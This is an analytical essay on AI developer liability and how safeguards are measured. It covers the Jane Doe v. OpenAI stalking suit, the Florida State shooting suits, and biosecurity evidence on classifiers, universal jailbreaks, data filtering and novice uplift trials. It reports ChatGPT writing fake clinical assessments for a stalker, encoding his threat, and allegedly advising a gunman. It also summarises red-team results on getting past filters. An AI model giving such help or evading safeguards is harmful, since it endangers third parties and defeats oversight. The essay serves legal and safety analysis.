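Doe's allegations come from *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by Ali Moghaddas of Edelson PC, the firm that also represents the Raines. The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, spent months talking to GPT-4o and came to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. After Doe ended their relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of reports on her, styled as psychological assessments. One scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent the reports to her family,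 friends and colleagues.

On 28 August OpenAI's automatic system deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the company replied that day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no more appeals. A day later it apologised and restored his access, a decision Doe attributes to a human reviewer. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. A support agent called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. Over the next two months he left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a threatening message, which he sent to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial, but in April it ordered his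 release because the state had been too slow to move him to a mental health facility.

Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer who commented on the case for the Daily Journal, called the reinstatement a decision by a human being "with full information" and therefore harder to defend than the AI's behavior. That may overstate what the reviewer knew. Doe has not seen the chat logs. Her lawyers say the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when the reviewer checked it, but their evidence is a screenshot the man sent her about four weeks later. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that another title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses, though it sounds like a plan for murder. The man's list of files supports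 that guess, since one of them discusses 400 million asphyxiations in the womb every night. Text like that could easily set off a mass-casualty detector by mistake. The reviewer may have correctly judged that the man was not building a weapon but missed that he was stalking someone.

This creates a scope-of-risk problem for Doe. An account ban for mass-casualty weapons is meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks, much as the pens in *Gorris* were meant to prevent disease. Her lawyers reply that the bomb-threat charges fit the original flag, but her own injuries came from the stalking. Their better argument is that a reviewer who opens an account should consider any danger it reveals, and they allege that the man named his targets in his chats. Within days of getting his account back, he also sent OpenAI's Trust and Safety team a link to one of the reports, with Doe's full name on it. Her November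 notice avoids the problem because in it she warned OpenAI of the same harm she is suing over.

Most of that harm is emotional, and courts are reluctant to compensate emotional harm in negligence cases without a physical injury. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of care to emotional and economic injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Writing dozens of fake clinical assessments for a stalker to circulate would plausibly be such a wrong.

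### What the judge ordered

In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Doe's lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI do more than ban the man. They wanted the company to check for new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn police and other potential victims, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI offered only to suspend the account and take some steps against new ones.

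On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, but its claim that it first learned of the situation that day is hard to reconcile with its written reply to Doe five months earlier.

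The order does not establish that OpenAI was negligent. A judge considering a temporary restraining order weighs how likely the claimant is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime, and locking one account barely burdens OpenAI. The company objected that a total ban could violate the man's right to free speech, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The Volokh Conspiracy shares the concern, partly because the man had no chance to be heard, but notes that OpenAI could have cut him off voluntarily without raising a constitutional problem.

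### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised him on the gun, the ammunition, and the place and time that would lead to the most victims. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and Elizabeth Mall, an injured bystander, sued in July. Reese Gourley, another survivor, filed a third suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

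In *Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Mall's lawyers allege that ChatGPT discussed how many victims it takes to get national attention and failed to flag, suspend or report the conversations. They quote OpenAI's description of how it handles users who plan to harm others, in which software sends the conversations to a small team that can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats to the police. But OpenAI published that description in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it is weak evidence of what the company could do in April. The description is more damaging in Doe's case because it appeared two days before OpenAI suspended her stalker.

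OpenAI told the press in May that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources. In September it asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits. It argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also relies on the First Amendment, a defence that one victim's widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

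The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. The closest Florida precedent is a May 2025 decision that let most claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The judge was also not ready to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But the person who died in that case was the chatbot's user, whereas the Florida State victims took no part in the ChatGPT conversations at issue and were harmed by someone else's crime.

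OpenAI's claim that it could not have known is ambiguous. Its servers held the messages, and Joshi's lawyers argue, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that the questions together revealed a possible plan aimed at the campus. But a company can store a message that neither its staff nor its software has noticed. Mall alleges that OpenAI failed to flag the conversations, which is different from ignoring a flag. OpenAI can't make that claim about Doe's stalker, because its software had flagged him and his victim had written to the company.

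The general rule on the duty to warn favors OpenAI, because people seldom have to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. California made an exception for therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A university psychologist thought a patient was dangerous and told campus police, who detained the man, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The sequence closely resembles Doe's allegations, but the duty rests on the relationship between therapist and patient, and it is not obvious that OpenAI has such a relationship with each of its hundreds of millions of users.

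### Would a block have changed the outcome?

Blocking a dangerous user takes up to five steps. The company has to detect the danger, suspend the account, review the suspension, keep the user from returning, and report the danger if someone is at risk.

| Step | Doe's stalker | Florida State University |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software flagged him in August, perhaps for the wrong hazard; Doe identified the right one in November | OpenAI allegedly failed to flag the conversations |
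| Suspend | OpenAI suspended him in August but not after Doe's notice | OpenAI allegedly left the account open |
| Review | OpenAI upheld the suspension, then reversed it within a day | No review alleged |
| Prevent return | OpenAI restored the account itself | Not relevant without a suspension |
| Report | OpenAI allegedly warned neither Doe nor the police | OpenAI allegedly told nobody |

After a lasting ban, Doe's stalker could still have opened an account with another email address or used a rival chatbot, and he already had a stock of reports to send. The voicemails did not require AI, and free websites can encode a message in seconds.

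His own emails suggest, however, that he could not easily have replaced the account. He told Doe that ChatGPT used to call him "metabolically broken" and accepted his findings only after "thousands of hours" of input. A new account or another chatbot would have started without that history and might have disagreed with him for weeks. When OpenAI was slow to restore his paid subscription, he wrote that it was a matter of life or death. This also suggests that a ban might have provoked him. A ban would probably have reduced the number of new reports, but its effect on the threats is less certain. Doe would have learned little from a warning, but a referral to the police, with the logs attached, might have brought her protection sooner.

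In the Florida case, suspension looks much less useful. Mall's lawyers say that Ikner uploaded pictures of weapons for ChatGPT to identify, so he may already have had the weapons, and a student can find out when his student union is busy. The lawyers' claim that he could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT is hard to believe. OpenAI's point about public information is therefore a good answer to the claim that it should have suspended his account.

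According to PBS, Joshi's suit says ChatGPT needed guardrails that would let someone know the police might have to investigate. Even if every fact ChatGPT supplied was in the campus library, that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI should have reported him, because a police visit could still have stopped the attack. It is unclear whether there was time for one. Mall's lawyers place the conversations in the "days and hours" before the shooting, and if the clearest messages came that morning, a reviewer and the police would have had very little time to act.

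Blocking a user does the most good when the model provides something they can't easily get elsewhere. Otherwise, reporting the user to police matters more. Suspending an account without reporting it could make things worse, because the company can no longer see what a dangerous person is planning. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI told the Canadian government in February 2026 that it would strengthen referrals to police and make its safeguards harder to evade.

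### Testing the human reviewers

OpenAI reviewed the stalker's account twice in two days and reached opposite conclusions, so at least one review was wrong. Both would count as successes in a log of completed reviews. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human review can be oversight in name only. A developer can test whether its reviewers have all three.

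Airports test their X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into the scans. An AI developer could likewise plant invented accounts in the review queue. Some would belong to stalkers, and others to novelists or people with strange but harmless theories, so that the test catches both missed stalkers and false alarms. If reviewers catch all of 50 planted stalkers, they could still be missing about 6% of real ones, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. The developer should also plant fake abuse notices to check whether they reach anyone who can ban a user. Doe sent her notice to both Trust and Safety and general support, and only support replied.

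The override rate is the share of automatic suspensions that reviewers reverse. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers approve whatever the software does, or that the software is accurate. If they also uphold most of the planted false alarms, they are approving suspensions without properly checking them. Having two reviewers judge the same account separately is another useful check, but the raw agreement between them can mislead. If each upholds 95% of suspensions at random, they will still agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905).

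Nobody can assess thousands of hours of conversation in two minutes, so a very short time per case is strong evidence of a bad review. A long time is weaker evidence of a good one, because the reviewer may not have been working throughout. A record of which conversations the reviewer opened is more informative. In Doe's case, it could show whether anyone at OpenAI saw the names of the people the man was targeting.

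The developer should also count how many of the accounts it restores receive another flag or complaint. Doe's notice arrived 11 weeks after the reinstatement. A company that tracked restored accounts would have reopened the case, treating the notice as a sign that the first review had failed.

More thorough review reduces users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and lets outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Planted cases don't add to this problem because their conversations are invented.

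### Hosted models and open weights

A developer can suspend users' accounts only if it runs the model itself. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through accounts, so the developer can also keep logs and filter answers. It can restrict a powerful model to vetted customers, which leaves reviewers with far fewer accounts to watch.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer receives no logs, has no account to suspend and cannot recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. If Doe's stalker had used such a model, Judge Kahn would have had no account to lock, and only the stalker would have had the chats. Open weights give users privacy and let outside researchers study a model closely,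 but they rule out most of the controls in this section.

The law may nevertheless treat the open release more leniently. Liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers, as Ramakrishnan warns, and it can also reward the riskier choice, because a victim must show that a missing safeguard would probably have prevented the attack. Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard against writing malware. On a hosted model, it would have stopped 60% of attackers, so a victim can meet that test. On an open model, it would have stopped only 5%, because most attackers would have removed it. The victim of the open model loses on causation because the developer's choice to release the model openly made the safeguard nearly useless.

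Because OpenAI hosted the model, Doe can also point to a flag, a reversal and an unanswered notice as evidence. Someone harmed with an open model may struggle even to prove which model the attacker used.

A claimant can avoid part of this problem by arguing that the release itself was careless. The developer will reply that the attacker would have used another open model. That defence is strong if equally capable models were already available, but weak for the first developer to release a dangerous capability.

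### Stolen anthrax and stolen weights

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to protect them from theft. The Florida Supreme Court considered a similar duty in *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a Florida tabloid publisher, died in October 2001 after inhaling anthrax from that autumn's letter attacks. His widow sued the federal government and a private laboratory, alleging that poor security had let someone take the anthrax from a laboratory. The court held that a laboratory handling such dangerous materials owes the public reasonable care to keep others from taking and spreading them, rejecting the government's argument that it had no duty to protect a stranger from another person's crime. The court did not decide whether the security had been careless or had caused the death. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million.

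Theft and misuse fall within the scope of the risk created by poor storage when they are the reason for storing something securely. The main reason to lock up anthrax is that someone might steal it and use it to kill. Likewise, if a developer guards its weights badly and a thief uses them to plan a biological attack, the developer can't dismiss the crime as a freak event. The victim must still prove that the poor storage caused the harm. A thief who uses stolen weights to write scam emails that any free model could have written gained little from the theft, and an attacker who paid for an account gained nothing from the poor storage.

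*Stevens* may also matter to the Florida State suits, because federal courts generally apply state tort law in such cases between citizens of different states. The victims can cite it against OpenAI's argument that it owed them no duty. OpenAI can reply that anthrax is deadly and hard to obtain, while ChatGPT gave out information that was easy to find. The duty in *Stevens* was also to keep something out of the wrong hands. The case therefore better supports the claim that OpenAI should have cut off the gunman's access than the claim that it should have called the police, although calling the police was more likely to save lives.

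## Safeguards against biological misuse: what measurements show

Researchers have studied whether a model gives people anything they could not easily find elsewhere, and they have done so most closely for biological weapons. They have counted how often attackers get past a filter, compared novices' laboratory work with and without AI, and asked forecasters what the results mean for the chance of an outbreak. A safeguard can look excellent on one of these measures and nearly useless on another.

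To cause an outbreak with an AI model's help, a person has to intend to do it, get access to a model, get useful help from it, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. AI developers have little influence over intent. Account restrictions can limit access, but only to hosted models. Refusals, filters and the removal of dangerous material from training data can limit the help a model gives. Laboratory work depends on skill, equipment and suppliers' checks on their customers, and after the pathogen is released, only police and public health agencies can limit the damage. Evaluations and red-teaming only show developers where the preventive controls are weak.

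An attacker has to pass every stage, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. But blocking the model's help removes only the advantage it would have given.

### Filters on questions and answers

Anthropic guards its models with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that detect dangerous exchanges. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate artificial training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, in which one classifier screened the user's input and another screened the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic reported that in a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one.

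Those prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker who meets a refusal tries something else. Anthropic therefore also pays people to attack the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four versions this way. Red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of a set of questions. The set had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

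| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the input | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

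The production version adds little computation because its first stage uses the guarded model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway. This stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for the original system. A developer accused of negligence will find it much harder to justify leaving out a filter that adds so little computation.

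The vulnerability rate falls with each version, but the counts are too small to rank the versions reliably. If the oldest and newest versions were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The testing rounds also differed, since Anthropic changed the guarded model between some and the questions and bounty between others.

Whether red-teamers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who they are. In the bounty programme, nobody found an attack on the third system that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

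Counting blocked attacks can also understate a filter's protection, because some attacks that evade it make the model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science test, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker using these methods gets much less reliable answers, and a novice may be unable to tell which ones are wrong.

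The one high-risk vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours of red-teaming to find. That would deter someone acting on impulse, but someone willing to spend months in a laboratory could spare the time. Few such people would have a red-teamer's skill, however.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Classifiers run alongside the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data for comparison. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

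The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological threats, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

Because the researchers controlled each model's training data, the comparison gives unusually clean evidence that filtering removed the knowledge. It is weaker evidence about risk, since the study measured models' test scores rather than what people achieved with them. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and a much larger model might be able to infer some of the missing material from the ordinary biology that has to stay in its training data. Even so, data filtering is one of the few controls that remain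 in place after a developer publishes a model's weights.

### Repeated tests by the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of several developers, so it can compare models over time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The effort required was rising, however, and for biological misuse the expert time needed went from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

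Two models are a small sample. The testers also presumably gained experience between testing the first and the second, and if so, the safeguards improved more than the figures indicate.

The time an expert needs to break the system is a more useful measure than the share of attacks blocked, because that share depends on which attacks the tester includes. A developer could raise the share from 90% to 99% by adding a few thousand weak attempts to the test set, without increasing the time an expert needs.

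### Do models help novices?

Researchers call the extra ability that people gain from a model "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against the word because it assumes the effect is positive, and recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison instead. The trials of biology novices differ in all four, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

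Two early trials are now mainly of historical interest. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. The research organisation RAND had small teams plan biological attacks with and without a model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

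Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus, using a harmless virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

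Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the result does not rule out that the models helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that the models multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

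The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers. The gap between the groups therefore estimates how much a perfect filter could have achieved for these tasks, novices and models.

Newer models might widen that gap. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, reanalysed the trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a step in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, which requires no manual skill. The original count suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, but by the end only 29 were using both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The models in the trial had often given bad advice that 2026 models no longer give.

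Of the people who reached the hands-on stage with the right materials, 21% succeeded on the original count and 41% on the new count. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right fragments despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. But the possible size of the difference makes the trial a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model released in late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models.

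Models already help much more with biology work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The study was small, with ten people who alternated between working with and without models and another 47 who typically did one task each, but the effect is too large to dismiss. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

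The largest planning trial, by contrast, found no material uplift in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, for which researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with some relevant education but no expertise. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only the internet, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which method had produced them, and rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans.

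To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scale, and appear both in plans written with the model and in plans revised with it. This strict criterion guards against false alarms, but it could miss a model that is good only at repairing an existing plan, even though a real attacker needs help with only one of the two tasks.

These results are compatible, because a novice can answer many more questions correctly without producing a better plan, and can have a better plan but still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on laboratory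 inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills.

### What uplift means for causation

Suppose a developer leaves out a filter, an attacker gets help from the model, and the victims sue. They have to show that the attack would probably have failed without that help. A trial can give a rough estimate. If the model multiplies a novice's chance of success by R, then one in every R successful attackers who used it would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference is therefore

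(R − 1) / R

which is above 50% only if R is greater than 2. American courts have reasoned this way about drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required proof that a morning-sickness medicine had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

If R is 1.4, as Hong and colleagues estimate, the chance is about 29% and the victims lose. If R is 2.6, the top of their range, the chance is about 62% and the victims win, so the trial's results are compatible with either verdict. If newer models raised R to 5, the chance would be 80%.

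The formula can understate the model's role if the model misleads some people who would have succeeded without it, because it must then have helped more people than the overall difference suggests. Evidence about the individual attacker can also outweigh the average. If the chat logs show that he was stuck for six weeks until the model explained his mistake, the court needs the average from 153 volunteers in Massachusetts less.

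### From blocked attacks to prevented harm

People discussing safeguards often confuse the share of attacks blocked, the change in what a user achieves, and the change in the probability of harm. An invented example shows how much these measures can differ.

If a filter blocks 95% of attempts to get dangerous help, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). This assumes, for simplicity, that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. The filter would stop only 36% of such attackers.

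Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work with the internet alone and a 6% chance with the model's help. The filter then lowers the average attacker's chance from 6% to 5.64%. If two people try each year and one completed project in 100 leads to an outbreak, the yearly chance of an outbreak falls from 0.120% to 0.113%. A filter that blocks 95% of attempts therefore reduces the risk by 6%.

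The same filter is worth much more if the model is more useful:

| | Model raises success from 5% to 6% | Model raises success from 5% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts blocked | 95% | 95% |
| Attacker's chance of success with the filter | 5.6% | 17.8% |
| Yearly chance of an outbreak without the filter | 0.12% | 0.50% |
| Yearly chance of an outbreak with the filter | 0.113% | 0.36% |
| Risk removed by this filter | 6% | 29% |
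| Risk removed by a perfect filter | 17% | 80% |

The benefit also depends on how many attempts each attacker gets. If the developer could limit each attacker to three, by closing accounts and keeping people from opening new ones, the filter would stop 86% of attackers. With the more useful model, it would remove 69% of the risk instead of 29%. A developer that reports only the 95% figure leaves out most of what determines the benefit.

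Nobody can run an experiment on the link between laboratory success and an outbreak, so researchers have asked forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial before its results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Some were experts in biosecurity or virology, and the others had strong forecasting records. The respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results.

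When the forecasters then imagined a future trial that found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. By their estimate, a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would only about double the risk, presumably because much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and people who already have the skills.

These numbers are educated guesses. The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The same forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The survey's specific percentages are less reliable than its general finding that the harm grows more slowly than the uplift.

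### When red-teaming lowers risk

Red-teaming lowers risk if engineers fix the faults it exposes and then check that the fixes hold. The Amazon trial was an evaluation rather than red-teaming, but it followed the same steps. The model gave material uplift for radiological attacks, so before wider release Amazon added training examples that targeted the problem and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded their thresholds when they retested it.

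Anthropic did something similar when attacks on its separate filters led it to design one that reads the user's input and the answer together. A retest is more convincing if it uses attacks the system was not trained on, because a filter can otherwise pass by recognising old attacks while remaining weak against new ones. Cunningham and colleagues did this in one experiment, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work had never gone into the training data.

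Fixing a weakness may achieve little if many others are just as easy to find. Suppose a red team finds five of a model's 50 equally accessible weaknesses, and the developer fixes them. The developer can truthfully report that it fixed every weakness the team found, but an attacker could find one of the other 45 almost as quickly as before. AISI's measure would show this, because the time to the next successful attack would barely change.

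Red-teaming produces a report and nothing more if the developer has already fixed the launch date, if nobody has the job of acting on the findings, or if the weights are already public and a fix cannot reach the copies. The usual statistics do not distinguish these cases from useful work. Cunningham and colleagues' 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the production system measure effort, and a company could spend as many hours without changing anything. A list of the faults, with the date of each fix and the result of each retest, would show whether the work was useful. The developer could publish the dates without revealing the details of the attacks.

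A single round of testing can discover a weakness, but showing that a fix worked requires a second round, which someone has to fund. AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that expert red-teaming takes so much labour that its testers usually try each scenario only once.

### What model reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports, also called system cards, with STREAM, a standard of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge them. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed from spring 2025.

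On their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. No report met the criteria for giving an example question, fully describing how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or stating what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. The last omission matters most for telling a control from paperwork, because a test could not have held back the release if no result could have changed the conclusion.

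Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although on one test the experts had faced a harder format.

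Newer reports describe more ambitious tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three from OpenAI's November 2026 report. The model predicted the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, invented methods for computational biology and carried out a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests measure what the model can do by itself, which helps in judging how much a safeguard might be worth. They don't measure whether the safeguard works or how far a novice would get with the model's help.

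The version of STREAM that Reed and colleagues used covers benchmark tests but not novice trials or red-teaming. Its criteria include how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, which would expose a rushed process, but not what the developer changed because of the results. A company could therefore meet all the criteria and still release the model unchanged after testing.

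## Outside evaluations: how often developers act on the findings

Outsiders can rarely see whether a developer's own tests lead to any change. When someone outside the company runs a test and publishes the result, outsiders can look for the company's response. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler did this for hundreds of reports. They found no adequate public response from the developer for 86% of the significant risks that outside evaluators had reported, though this does not establish that developers ignored those risks.

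### How the researchers counted responses

The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published them between March 2023 and August 2026. From these reports, the researchers kept adverse results from empirical tests that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. They then narrowed these results using criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

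| Stage of the count | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Significant risks without a qualifying company response | 154 |
| Significant risks with a qualifying company response | 25 |

A response counted only if the company announced a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The measure also had to be in proportion to the risk.

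The researchers judged hazards by the developers' own frameworks, so a company can't easily dismiss the findings as concerns it never shared. But the count leaves out harms the frameworks don't cover. A test that detected GPT-4o's safeguards weakening in long conversations with suicidal users might well not have counted, because OpenAI's scorecard for that model did not include self-harm.

The researchers also looked for effects on public policy and found one for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action. Governments are slow, and a finding from the summer of 2026 had only a few months to influence a rule. Still, so little binding action suggests that developers have almost always been free to decide whether to act on an outside finding.

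### When the public record is silent

The 25 qualifying responses are 14% of the 179 significant risks. That is not the share of findings that developers acted on. It is roughly a product of two shares:

share of findings acted on × share of those actions documented well enough to count

The study measures only the share of findings that developers documented acting on, which was 14%. The share they actually acted on would be 14% if they documented everything they did, or 56% if they documented a quarter of it.

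Developers probably do much more in response to outside evaluations than they document. A company that strengthens a filter after an outside report, but announces the change without mentioning the report, is counted as not having responded. Developers may also withhold details of a fix because those details can help attackers look for a way around it. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which lets it decide what to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards vary substantially in how they describe outside involvement. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers 186 release reports, found that developers' reporting on social impacts was also sparse and often superficial.

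Lawyers may also discourage companies from saying publicly that an evaluation led to a fix. In US federal courts, victims generally cannot use a fix made after their injury to prove negligence, but that rule doesn't cover fixes made before the injury. Publicly thanking an evaluator for finding a fault also makes it easy for a later victim to prove that the company knew about the hazard.

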